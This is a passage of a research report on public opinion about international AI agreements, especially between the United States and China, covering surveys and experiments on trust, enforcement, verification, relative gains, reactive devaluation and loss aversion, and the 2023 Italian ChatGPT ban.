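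In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2026) ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between. This is compatible with a preference for UN drafts, because someone can trust their own government and still doubt that 120 other countries would accept a text it had written. But the result is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, because each public would know that the government it trusts least had helped to write the text.

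### Who enforces it and who runs the systems

Enforcement could raise support by making rules look more effective, or lower it because enforcement from outside means giving up some sovereignty. Gallego and colleagues report strong support for "some enforcement mechanisms", so perceived effectiveness seems to have outweighed concern about sovereignty. They do not say in words whether people preferred global, multilateral or domestic enforcement, a comparison that would show how much sovereignty people are willing to give up.

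An experiment on world government also suggests that people can accept strong international institutions once they know what the institutions would do. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli asked more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about the idea. International majorities rejected it only when the researchers left it unspecified and gave each country equal weight. The experiment wasn't about AI, and a world government is a much larger step than an inspectorate for data centres, but the result is a reason to expect that a vague AI agreement would get less support than a detailed one.

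Opponents can also supply their own description of an agreement. In November 2026, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). Gallego's respondents had read "global enforcement" in a neutral list two years earlier.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) uses the spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults that also produced RAND's figures on American leadership. In that survey, 78 per cent of respondents rated the importance of oversight in general at 6 or more out of 10. The survey also asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational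 partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among those who chose an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, placing them ahead of both the US government and private firms. Sargent and colleagues call this striking because the same respondents highly valued American leadership in AI, and 72 per cent rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more out of 10.

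They interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. But the question was about trust, so the answer could also express distrust, since someone who trusts neither governments nor companies with such systems would have had to choose it. If many people chose it for that reason, the most common view was distrust of every institution listed, which any agreement would have to overcome.

Sargent and colleagues also estimated how people's attitudes related to their choice of institution, holding age, income, sex and the other attitudes constant. The table shows their estimates, converted into the change in the odds of choosing an institution over "none of the above" when an attitude rises by one point on the ten-point scale. For example, a 20 per cent rise changes odds of 1 to 1 into 1.2 to 1.

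| One point more on | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | Private firms | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | +23% | No clear change | −9% | +12% |
| Importance of US leadership | +18% | +28% | +19% | +26% |
| Concern about Chinese leadership | No clear change | No clear change | +11% | +14% |

People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose every one of these institutions, so they seem mainly to have had firmer opinions. They leaned towards the US government only a little more than towards a multinational partnership. People more concerned about China were more likely to choose only the two options that would most clearly keep the United States in control. People can therefore want the United States to lead and still accept multinational oversight, but those who fear China are more inclined to want an American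 institution in charge. These associations come from one survey and don't prove that fear of China causes the preference.

Managing and operating AI systems also differs from enforcing an agreement between states. The term "multinational partnership" does not specify which nations belong to it, and respondents who pictured the United States working with Britain and Japan may not want China as a partner.

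### Whether the other side will comply

Only one poll in this report, from 2024, asked Americans about Chinese compliance with an AI agreement. America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development, and only 4 per cent trusted it a great deal. The sponsor is partisan, and naming the Communist Party instead of China may have lowered trust. But most respondents in both US parties were distrustful, including 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats.

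More recent polls ask about China in general. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports a poll from November 2026, just after Trump met Xi. In it, 60 per cent of Americans had a negative view of China (28 per cent called it an enemy and 32 per cent unfriendly), and 21 per cent had a positive one (17 per cent called it friendly and 4 per cent an ally). The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Clear majorities in 11 of those countries put China ahead of the United States in AI, but China was not the most trusted country.

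People can want a deal with a country they distrust. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (Montanaro, 2026) reports a May poll in which Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance, but also wanted to keep a strong trading relationship with it and reduce tariffs. Trade is an easier case than AI restraint, because shoppers notice lower prices whether or not China keeps its other promises, while the benefit of a limit on AI depends on the other side keeping to it.

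Distrust can also ease fairly quickly. The share of Australians who trusted China to act responsibly in the world rose by eight points in a year to 28 per cent, according to the Lowy Institute's *Trust in China* (2026). In both of Li's surveys, people who supported international cooperation and saw AI as beneficial were more trusting of a wide range of actors, including the rival government. Li suggests that emphasising shared benefits may help narrow the gap. It may, but if trust is what makes people willing to cooperate, a new message would change little.

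If one side expects the other to cheat, a mutual agreement starts to look like a unilateral slowdown. The 2024 poll gives a rough idea of how much support an agreement could lose as a result. At first, 66 per cent of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19 per cent preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 per cent preferred limits and 33 per cent preferred allowing rapid development. The question was about domestic policy, so the loss for an actual agreement could be larger or smaller.

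Verification reduces the need for trust because it lets parties detect cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. Until the technology improves, a well-verified agreement would probably need to let foreign inspectors into places that governments and companies would prefer to keep closed.

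No published experiment appears to have tested whether verification raises public support for an AI agreement. The nearest substitute is enforcement in the six-country experiment, but that concerns who makes parties comply, not whether anyone can detect violations. Some respondents may have assumed that global enforcement included inspections, while others may have pictured only penalties.

Survey evidence suggests that people like independent checks in general. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Social Europe, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent body to oversee generative AI. Support was lowest in Italy and South Korea, at about 60 per cent, and exceeded 80 per cent in the United Kingdom. However, many respondents may have pictured a regulator in their own country. People who expect a rival country to cheat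 should favour inspections of its data centres, but they may dislike having its inspectors in their own. Whether verification increases support for an agreement depends on which reaction is stronger, and nobody seems to have measured that. Support may also depend on whether each side gives equal access, since people often care whether concessions match.

### What the agreement limits

The risks that worry people most are not always the ones they most want an international agreement to cover. Gallego and colleagues asked respondents to rate seven risks from AI and rank their top three. Autonomous weapons and job displacement came up most often. But when the same people chose between agreements, proposals to protect user data did better. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest people may expect governance to be more effective on privacy. That seems plausible, because many people have already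 encountered privacy rules and can imagine an agreement that extends them, while a treaty that protects jobs is harder to picture. Restrictions on user data also don't require a country to give up a weapon that its rivals might keep.

None of the proposals in the experiment mentioned a specific limit on training more capable systems, such as a compute cap or a pause, though a respondent who read about "general risk" might have thought of one. The results are therefore much better evidence about restraints on deployment than about restraints on development.

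A ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control, is the only specific treaty on which Americans have been surveyed after hearing both sides. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents received a briefing and then the strongest arguments for and against the treaty. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text. Respondents judged each argument before deciding whether the United States should work towards a treaty to ban the development of these weapons and set up an international agency to enforce the ban.

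Between 60 and 64 per cent of the sample found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that enemies could gain the upper hand if the United States and its allies held back. Between 74 and 81 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing, including the danger of losing control of the weapons and the claim that nobody will truly know the risks until armies deploy them. In the end 74 per cent favoured the treaty, so at least 34 per cent (60 + 74 − 100) must have supported it despite finding an argument against it convincing.

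This makes the 74 per cent more robust than the result of an ordinary poll, whose respondents may never have thought of the objections. The fear of helping an enemy, which resembles the main objection to an AI agreement with China, did not produce a majority against the treaty. Still, a balanced briefing tests support less severely than a one-sided political campaign would. Respondents also endorsed working towards a treaty without learning which countries would join or what the United States would do if Russia or China refused. Because they judged the ban and the enforcement agency together, the result doesn't show whether the agency raised or lowered support.

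Support had been 81 per cent in March 2024. If the earlier sample was of similar size, chance alone would rarely produce a seven-point fall. Support for the surveys' domestic proposals changed less.

| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before AI may make decisions that affect people's lives | 81% | 79% | −2 |
| Government audits of such systems already in use | 77% | 78% | +1 |
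| Disclosure of how companies trained them, on request | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | −4 |
| Labels on deepfakes that people share publicly | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | −7 |

A general loss of interest in regulating AI would have lowered the other figures by a similar amount. The fall doesn't look like a party dispute either, as 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats supported the treaty in 2025, although the US government opposed such a ban. The overall figure is lower than both, so support must have been weakest among people who belong to neither party. Some Americans may have come to see autonomous weapons as necessary in modern war, or grown more doubtful that other countries would honour a ban. The Program for Public Consultation's figures can't separate these explanations,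 because the treaty was both the only military proposal and the only international one.

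## Why a favourable deal can still be disliked at home

A deal that leaves a country better off can still be unpopular there. People also care about what the rival gets and who proposed the deal. They may not notice a disaster the deal prevents, and those who lose from the deal often fight harder than those who gain. Researchers have studied these effects in trade, arms control and disaster spending, but hardly at all in AI.

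An invented deal shows how they might apply. Suppose China proposes, and the United States accepts, a three-year agreement that neither country will train an AI model using more than a fixed amount of compute. Each country's inspectors may count the chips in the other's largest data centres. American companies have to cancel ten planned training runs and Chinese companies only five, because the Americans had planned more. Suppose also that economists could measure the effects, which in practice they could not. The United States avoids $200 billion of damage from accidents and cyberattacks but loses $50 billion because new products arrive late, so the deal leaves it $150 billion better off. China is $250 billion better off.

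### When the rival gains more

A relative gain is what one country gains compared with a rival. By that measure, the invented deal is a loss for the United States, because China gains $100 billion more. Someone who expects China to turn wealth or technology into military power may oppose the deal for that reason, even though Americans would gain $150 billion from it.

In *Deescalating a Trade War*, Quek and Yeung (2026) describe an experiment they ran in August 2018, early in the US-China trade war. They recruited 850 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that the United States proposed to remove import limits on a trading partner, and that this would make citizens of both countries better off. The partner was China for some respondents and an unnamed "Country X" for the rest. Half the respondents also read that the partner's citizens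 would gain significantly more than Americans. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

When respondents learned that China would gain more, average support fell by 0.71 points, although the American gain was unchanged. When Country X would gain more, support fell by 0.29 points, which could be due to chance. Quek and Yeung conclude that people care about relative gains most when the partner is China. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that relative gains matter at all. The two falls differ by 0.42 points, and the reported p-values imply that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine.

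Nationalists, defined as people who agreed that everyone should support their country even when it is wrong, reacted most strongly to reading that China would gain more. Those who read this gave the policy an average of 2.76, just below the midpoint of the scale, even though they knew it would benefit Americans. Other respondents who read it rated the policy 1.29 points higher on average. Without that information, the two groups hardly differed. Nationalists were a little over a quarter of the respondents who read that China would gain more, but there were only 62 of them, so their average is imprecise.

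### Fairness and the trade-war experiments

Many people care about fairness as well as relative gains, so they may dislike a deal even when their own country comes out ahead. In the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Many people reject a low offer, giving up money to avoid an unfair split. Economists call the dislike of unequal outcomes inequality aversion, and some people feel it even when the inequality favours them.

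Quek and Yeung tested how these motives combine when two rivals try to end a trade war. In April and May 2023, they surveyed 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese citizens, with samples matched to each country's population by sex, age, ethnicity and region. Respondents imagined that it was 2025 and the two countries were in a trade war costly to both. In this scenario, one country removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods and called for joint efforts to end the war.

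The researchers randomly varied which country moved first and how the other responded. The second country could remove tariffs on $100 billion of goods in return (balanced reciprocity) or on $150 billion, which was more than it had received (super-reciprocity). It could also remove tariffs on only $50 billion (semi-reciprocity, or partial reciprocity) or keep all its tariffs. This made eight versions of the story, and the researchers used the same eight in both countries. Respondents then said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation. The researchers did not ask about the leader or the government because that would have been a sensitive question in China.

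The table shows the share of each group that approved. Some of its figures follow from the differences and ranges that Quek and Yeung report.

| First move | Response | Americans who approved of US conduct | Chinese who approved of China's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| US removes tariffs on $100bn | China removes $150bn | 77% | 79% |
| US removes tariffs on $100bn | China removes $100bn | 79% | 77% |
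| US removes tariffs on $100bn | China removes $50bn | 63% | 84% |
| US removes tariffs on $100bn | China removes nothing | 60% | 70% |
| China removes tariffs on $100bn | US removes $150bn | 67% | 76% |
| China removes tariffs on $100bn | US removes $100bn | 72% | 76% |
| China removes tariffs on $100bn | US removes $50bn | 69% | 67% |
| China removes tariffs on $100bn | US removes nothing | 45% | 63% |

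Each group had roughly 200 to 250 people, so a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be chance.

Support fell when the rival returned less than it had received. Among Americans, approval of the US move was 79 per cent when China matched it and 63 per cent when China returned half. Among Chinese respondents, approval of China's move fell from 76 to 67 per cent when the United States returned half. In both countries, approval was hardly higher after a half-sized response than after none. Quek and Yeung suggest that people sort responses into two categories, those that at least match the first concession and those that don't. This would also explain why neither public approved more when the rival returned $150 billion instead of $100 billion.

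People were much more forgiving when their own country returned half. Among Americans, 69 per cent approved when the United States answered China's $100 billion concession with one of $50 billion, compared with 45 per cent when it gave nothing. Among Chinese respondents, 84 per cent approved when China returned half, and 70 per cent when it gave nothing. Each public seems to consider a half-sized concession reasonable from its own country but a snub from its rival. Quek and Yeung connect this to research showing that people give more weight to the signals their country sends than to those it receives. People also tend to see an action such as a naval deployment as defensive when their own side takes it and hostile when the other side does.

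A government that returns slightly less than it received loses little or no support at home but makes the deal less popular in the other country, which could make an agreement harder to sustain. In the experiment, China's half-sized response was at least as popular among Chinese respondents as an equal one, but it lowered Americans' approval of the US government by 16 points.

More Americans approved when their country made a relative loss against China than when it made a relative gain. When the United States kept its tariffs after China had removed some, gaining $100 billion relative to China, 45 per cent approved, compared with 60 per cent when China kept its tariffs after an American cut and the United States lost the same relative amount. The 15-point gap is too large to put down to chance. If Americans had wanted above all to beat China, more of them should have approved of the gain.

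Respondents rated how their country had behaved, not whether they were happy with the outcome, so this doesn't mean that Americans like to lose. Someone can think it was right to make a generous offer and still resent the rival for ignoring it. Among Chinese respondents, 70 per cent approved when China refused to respond and 63 per cent when the United States refused. That gap runs in the opposite direction to the American one, but it is small enough to be chance.

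Respondents' comments give some support to the idea that fairness mattered. Of the 58 Americans who disapproved when the United States returned half, 50 gave a usable explanation, and 32 of those mentioned unequal or unfair treatment. Most of the others opposed trade with China on principle. Very few Chinese respondents disapproved when China returned half, and only two of those who did mentioned fairness. Concern for fairness was not universal. In both countries, the extra approval for responding over doing nothing came mainly from people who were not strongly nationalistic, while nationalists mostly approved of whatever their country did.

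People also care about reciprocity in other economic matters. *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment* (Chilton, Milner and Tingley, 2017) reports a conjoint experiment in which 2,010 American and 1,659 Chinese adults judged whether their government should block foreign companies from buying domestic ones. When the buyer's home country prohibited similar purchases, opposition was 16 percentage points higher among Americans and 19 points higher among the Chinese. The paper also found suggestive evidence that people are keener to punish a country for closing its market than to reward one for opening it. If the same is true of AI agreements, a government would lose more support when the other side appeared to cheat than it would gain when the other side did more than it promised.

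In the invented AI deal, both countries obey the same limit, but American companies cancel ten training runs and Chinese companies cancel five. An opponent could describe the deal as a concession that China only half returned. A supporter could answer that the limit is identical and that China simply had fewer runs to cancel. Respondents in the trade experiment could easily compare $100 billion with $50 billion, but there is no agreed unit for comparing a cancelled training run, a chip and access to a data centre. An AI agreement therefore leaves more room to argue over whether both sides have given up the same amount, and the experiment can't show who would win that argument.

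### Suspicion of whatever a rival offers

People also tend to think less of a proposal when an adversary makes it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Ross (1995), *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes an experiment from the last years of the Cold War. Researchers told pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The plan was always the same, but some pedestrians heard that US President Ronald Reagan had proposed it, some that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had, and others that it came from unnamed analysts.

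When the plan was attributed to Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The share was 80 per cent when it was attributed to the neutral analysts and 44 per cent when it was attributed to Gorbachev. Reagan's name therefore added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36, so suspicion of the adversary mattered more than loyalty to the president. However, the respondents were passers-by in one part of California, and they judged whom the plan would benefit, not whether they would support it.

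*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same tendency in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to Israel's own government. In another study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side.

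People can also see their own government as the other side. In the study, Jewish hawks who were told that a proposal came from Israel's government, which was dovish at the time, saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. An American who distrusts the president might be just as suspicious of a deal the president had negotiated, whatever China's part in it.

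Some of this suspicion is reasonable. A rival will usually propose terms that suit it, so knowing who wrote a complicated text helps readers judge its likely effects. A voter who can't assess a compute threshold may do well to ask why Beijing wants it. But suspicion also misleads people. In the first Israeli study, participants who believed that the Palestinians had written the plan rated it lower, although their own side had written it.

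Maoz and colleagues also explored whether people interpret the terms themselves differently depending on who proposed them. This could be a particular problem for vaguely worded AI agreements. People can read a promise of "joint guardrails" as a real limit or as a trap, whereas a fixed threshold and a list of inspection sites are less open to interpretation. Precise wording might therefore reduce suspicion, but it would also make each side's concessions easier to count.

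The trade-war experiments provide an indirect check on the effect's strength. In two of the eight stories, both countries removed tariffs on $100 billion of goods, and the only difference was which country moved first. American approval was 79 per cent when the United States moved first and 72 per cent when China did. Chinese approval was 77 and 76 per cent respectively. The American gap is consistent with reactive devaluation, but it could be chance. It is also much smaller than the gap in the arms-control study, perhaps because respondents were rating their own country's conduct and could see exactly what each side had given.

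In other trade experiments, support for cooperation depended on who the partner was. Quek and Yeung describe one in which Schweinberger and Sattler asked people in the United States, Australia and Germany how to respond when another country cut its tariffs. Respondents were generally willing to reciprocate if that country was an ally such as Britain or Japan, but less willing if it was China or Russia. In a separate study by Schweinberger, both Americans and Chinese were less supportive of cooperation when the other country was accused of having a poor record of keeping its trade promises.

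Because China proposed the invented AI deal, opponents would naturally ask why China wants it, and could answer that China gains $250 billion. That would seem to confirm the suspicion that China proposed the deal for its own benefit, though this is no reason to reject a deal from which the United States also gains. The suspicion might be weaker if Washington had proposed the same text or the UN had drafted it. This fits the preference for UN-led drafts that Gallego and colleagues found in six countries, although people may like those drafts for other reasons.

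### No credit for harm that never happened

Much of the benefit of an AI restraint agreement would come from preventing accidents, attacks or losses of control. Voters can't see the events that were prevented, so they may not reward the government responsible.

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US election returns with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief, which helps people after a flood or storm, but not for preparedness, which is work done beforehand to limit the damage. Yet the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness was worth about $15 in later damage avoided.

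A government that responds to these incentives will spend too little on prevention, even if every voter would rather avoid the flood than receive a cheque after it. People who receive relief know what they got and when, but voters can't tell whether a year without a flood was due to good preparation or luck.

Healy and Malhotra compared places and elections that differed in many ways, and the statistical methods they used to allow for this are less reliable than random assignment. Many voters may also have ignored the preparedness spending because they never heard about it. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be front-page news, and a president might get credit for signing it long before anyone could tell whether it had prevented anything.

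The greater concern is that support could be weakest when an agreement comes up for renewal, even if it has succeeded. Suppose the invented deal works as intended and three years pass without a serious accident. The $200 billion of damage it prevented appears in no one's accounts, but the $50 billion cost of delay is visible in late products and lower company earnings. People also tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Supporters will say the deal worked, opponents will say the danger was never real, and the absence of a disaster is consistent with both claims.

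Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want safety rules before AI causes serious harm, so they clearly approve of prevention in principle. Voters might have said the same about flood defences. But no poll on AI has measured whether people would reward prevention with votes, which is the question Healy and Malhotra studied.

This mechanism would remove a reason for people to be grateful for an agreement, but would not by itself turn them against it. The government would therefore have less support when opponents point to the agreement's drawbacks.

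### Costs that fall on a few people

A policy can benefit millions of people slightly and hurt a few badly. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that the few often win. Each has enough at stake to pay for lobbying, and a small group can organise easily. Each member of a large group gains little, and gets the benefit whether or not they help to fight for it, so most do nothing.

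The invented AI deal fits this description. Its $200 billion of avoided damage comes to less than $600 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the $50 billion cost falls equally on four companies, each loses $12.5 billion. Each company could profitably spend up to $125 million on a campaign with a one per cent chance of avoiding that loss, while no citizen has a comparable reason to campaign for the deal.

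Research on foreign investment offers some support for this argument. Chilton and colleagues describe a study by Owen of 19 developed countries, in which countries with high union membership tended to restrict foreign investment more tightly. Owen argues that unions opposed to such investment use their political power to block it in their industries. Chilton and colleagues also describe work by Pandya, who argues that democracies restrict foreign investment less because the public benefits from its effect on wages, while autocracies listen more to local firms that want to keep competitors out. If Pandya is right, elections give the public some protection against the smaller group of local firms. Both researchers relied mainly on comparisons between countries, which can't rule out other explanations.

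Laboratory experiments give less support to Olson's view that large groups struggle to cooperate. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, gave people tokens that they could keep or contribute to a fund that benefited everyone in their group. Contrary to the usual prediction, groups of 40 and 100 people contributed at least as readily as groups of 4 and 10. But participants knew about the fund, could contribute without effort and faced no well-funded opponent. A citizen who wants to defend an AI treaty has to learn that it exists, find an organisation and give up time or money.

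Businesses may also be divided. Chilton and colleagues describe research by Crystal which found that American companies have not lobbied hard to restrict foreign investment at home, partly because they profit when other countries stay open to their own investment. An AI agreement could divide companies in a similar way. A company behind its competitors might welcome a cap that stops the leaders from pulling further ahead, and one that fears a serious accident might prefer a rule that binds everybody.

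Companies that oppose the deal could also use the public's other doubts to turn mild dislike into organised opposition. They would probably argue that China gains more, that China wrote the deal, or that the danger was exaggerated, rather than campaign on their own lost profits.

### Backlash is a risk, not the rule

The trade-war experiments show how a favourable deal can lose support, but they also show that most people back cooperation. In 15 of the 16 groups, a majority approved of how their country had acted. The only exception was the group of Americans who read that the United States had given nothing in return for China's concession. When the rival made the first concession, 67 to 72 per cent of Americans and 77 to 84 per cent of Chinese respondents approved of their country making one in return, whether it was smaller, equal or larger.

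Party made less difference than one might expect. Republicans approved less than Democrats in every version, but they too preferred any reciprocal concession to none. Members of the Chinese Communist Party approved strongly no matter what China did. Respondents who were comfortable with risk reacted much like everyone else, which suggests that fear of retaliation was not the only reason people supported a response.

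The most popular sequence began with an American concession that China matched or exceeded, which 77 to 79 per cent of people in both countries approved of. Moving first was a risk, though. If China had given nothing back, American approval would have been 19 points lower, at 60 per cent, but a majority would still have approved of the attempt.

Governments have also made lopsided agreements. Quek and Yeung note that in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994, India accepted tariff cuts of about 6 per cent in return for cuts of slightly more than 1 per cent on its exports. After 1934 the United States lowered tariffs under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, although European countries did not at first open their markets as much. These cases show that an unequal exchange doesn't always stop an agreement, but they don't show that the deals were popular.

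A climate treaty is more like an agreement to restrain AI than a tariff cut is, because each country gives something up to prevent a shared harm. Quek and Yeung describe a conjoint experiment by Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve in four advanced industrial democracies, including the United States. Support for a climate agreement rose as more countries took part and as those countries accounted for more of the world's emissions. People seem willing to make such sacrifices when they can see that others are making them too.

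The trade figures may not apply directly to AI. Quek and Yeung told all respondents that the trade war was costly to both countries, so respondents had a reason to want it to end. The study also did not include a version in which neither country made a concession, so its results can't show whether people prefer a deal to no deal. Removing a tariff can also lower prices within months, while an AI limit requires people to give up something now for a benefit they may never notice.

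No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of these four mechanisms on an AI agreement between states. The survey by Gallego and colleagues varied who drafted an AI agreement, but it gave respondents no information about who would gain more or whether the other side had matched their country's concessions. The University of Maryland's survey on autonomous weapons came closer to addressing relative gains, because respondents had to consider the argument that a ban could give enemies the upper hand. But every respondent also read the case for the ban, so we can't tell from the survey how much that argument reduced support.

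## What people expect to lose

Even an agreement that does more good than harm has drawbacks, such as a product that people can no longer use or one that never reaches them. How strongly people react to these drawbacks depends partly on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

### How a net gain can feel like a loss

Prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. It assumes that they judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is often what they have now. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how much a change of x dollars is worth to a typical person:

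- for a gain, v(x) = x^0.88
- for a loss, v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 means each extra dollar counts for slightly less than the one before. The loss weight of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain.

Suppose someone gains 100 and loses 60 from a deal, for a net gain of 40. The gain feels worth 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The loss feels like 60^0.88, or about 36.7, multiplied by a loss weight of 2.25, which comes to about 82.6, so the deal feels like a net loss of about 25. It would feel like a net gain only if the loss weight were below about 1.57 (57.5 / 36.7). At a weight of 2.25, the gain has to be about two and a half times as large as the loss before the deal feels like a net gain.

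The calculation assumes that people weigh the gain and the loss separately. Someone who subtracted the loss from the gain would see a net gain of 40, worth about 25.7. Subtracting is easy with two sums of money but harder with an AI agreement, because an accident that never happened and a product that disappeared have no common unit.

In the invented US-China deal from the previous section, the United States avoids $200 billion of damage and loses $50 billion. People with a loss weight of 2.25 would feel this as a gain only if they credited the agreement with preventing at least $126 billion of the damage, and voters rarely notice damage that a policy has prevented.

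### How large is loss aversion?

The figure of 2.25 comes from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who received a flat fee and made hypothetical choices on a computer. For a bet with a 50 per cent chance of losing $100, the median student wanted a possible win of $202.

Later researchers have mostly found a smaller loss weight. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Some very high estimates pull up the mean. An earlier version of the paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), gave a median of 1.69. It also covered two smaller meta-analyses. Neumann and Böckenholt, who studied how consumers choose between brands, found 1.49 in a basic model and 1.73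 in one that allowed for differences between studies. Walasek and colleagues reanalysed the original data from experiments with bets and found 1.31.

These differences are large enough to determine whether the deal in the example feels good or bad. The last column is only a rough guide, because the table uses an exponent of 0.88 throughout and the studies did not all use the same formula.

| Estimate | Loss weight | How a deal with +100 and −60 feels |
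|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, median | 2.25 | −25.1 |
| Brown and colleagues, mean | 1.955 | −14.2 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, fuller model | 1.73 | −6.0 |
| Brown and colleagues, median | 1.69 | −4.5 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, basic model | 1.49 | +2.8 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | +9.5 |

People also differ greatly in how loss averse they are. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured loss aversion with real money in three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 participants in total. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted bets that would lose money on average. Experts had expected 70 to 90 per cent to be loss averse, as earlier studies had found. Those studies relied mostly on laboratory and student samples, and Chapman and colleagues found more loss aversion among people with high cognitive ability, which may explain part of the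 difference. The economist Colin Camerer worked on both the surveys and the meta-analysis, so the conflicting results don't come from rival groups of researchers.

If about half of Americans don't weigh losses more heavily than gains, loss aversion may turn some voters against an agreement and have no effect on others. Willingness to bet a few dollars is also weak evidence of how people would view a treaty. The research gives a reason to expect losses to count for more than gains on average, but not a reliable estimate of how much more they would count in AI policy.

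### Future products and present ones

Loss aversion suggests that the public would resent a limit on deployment more than a limit on development, because a deployment limit can take away something people use, while a development limit stops them from gaining something better later.

In the example, suppose the 60 is the value of an AI assistant that someone already relies on. Losing it counts as −82.6 against a benefit worth 57.5, so the deal feels like a loss of 25. Now suppose the 60 is the value of a better assistant that the deal prevents. The person compares the same benefit with a forgone gain worth 36.7, and prefers the deal. Only the reference point differs between the two cases.

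This is only a hypothesis, and it depends on what people already count on. A patient waiting for a new drug could experience a delay as a loss. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 57 per cent of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research, far more than for any of the six other areas surveyed. Opponents of a limit on AI development could use this hope to make a future benefit feel like something the public already has.

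The closest real cases are three withdrawals of AI products, none of which resulted from an international agreement. An Italian regulator ordered one, OpenAI made another on its own initiative, and Chinese companies made the third as new national rules took effect.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the ban's effect on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in output among Italian users with the change among users in Austria and France, where ChatGPT remained available.

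Among Italian programmers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear change.

The size of the fall is very uncertain because releases are rare. Only about 2.4 per cent of these users make one on a given day, and the margin of error allows for a fall of anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths. The three other measures of activity did not clearly change.

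There is stronger evidence that people looked for ways round the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, about 9 per cent more Italians than expected used Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where its users are. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time getting round the ban and then carried on as before. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same ban, used only the first week of data because of concerns about circumvention.

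Some Italians complained. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) describes developers who wrote online that ChatGPT had become essential to their daily routine. Some people also warned that Italian developers and businesses would become less competitive.

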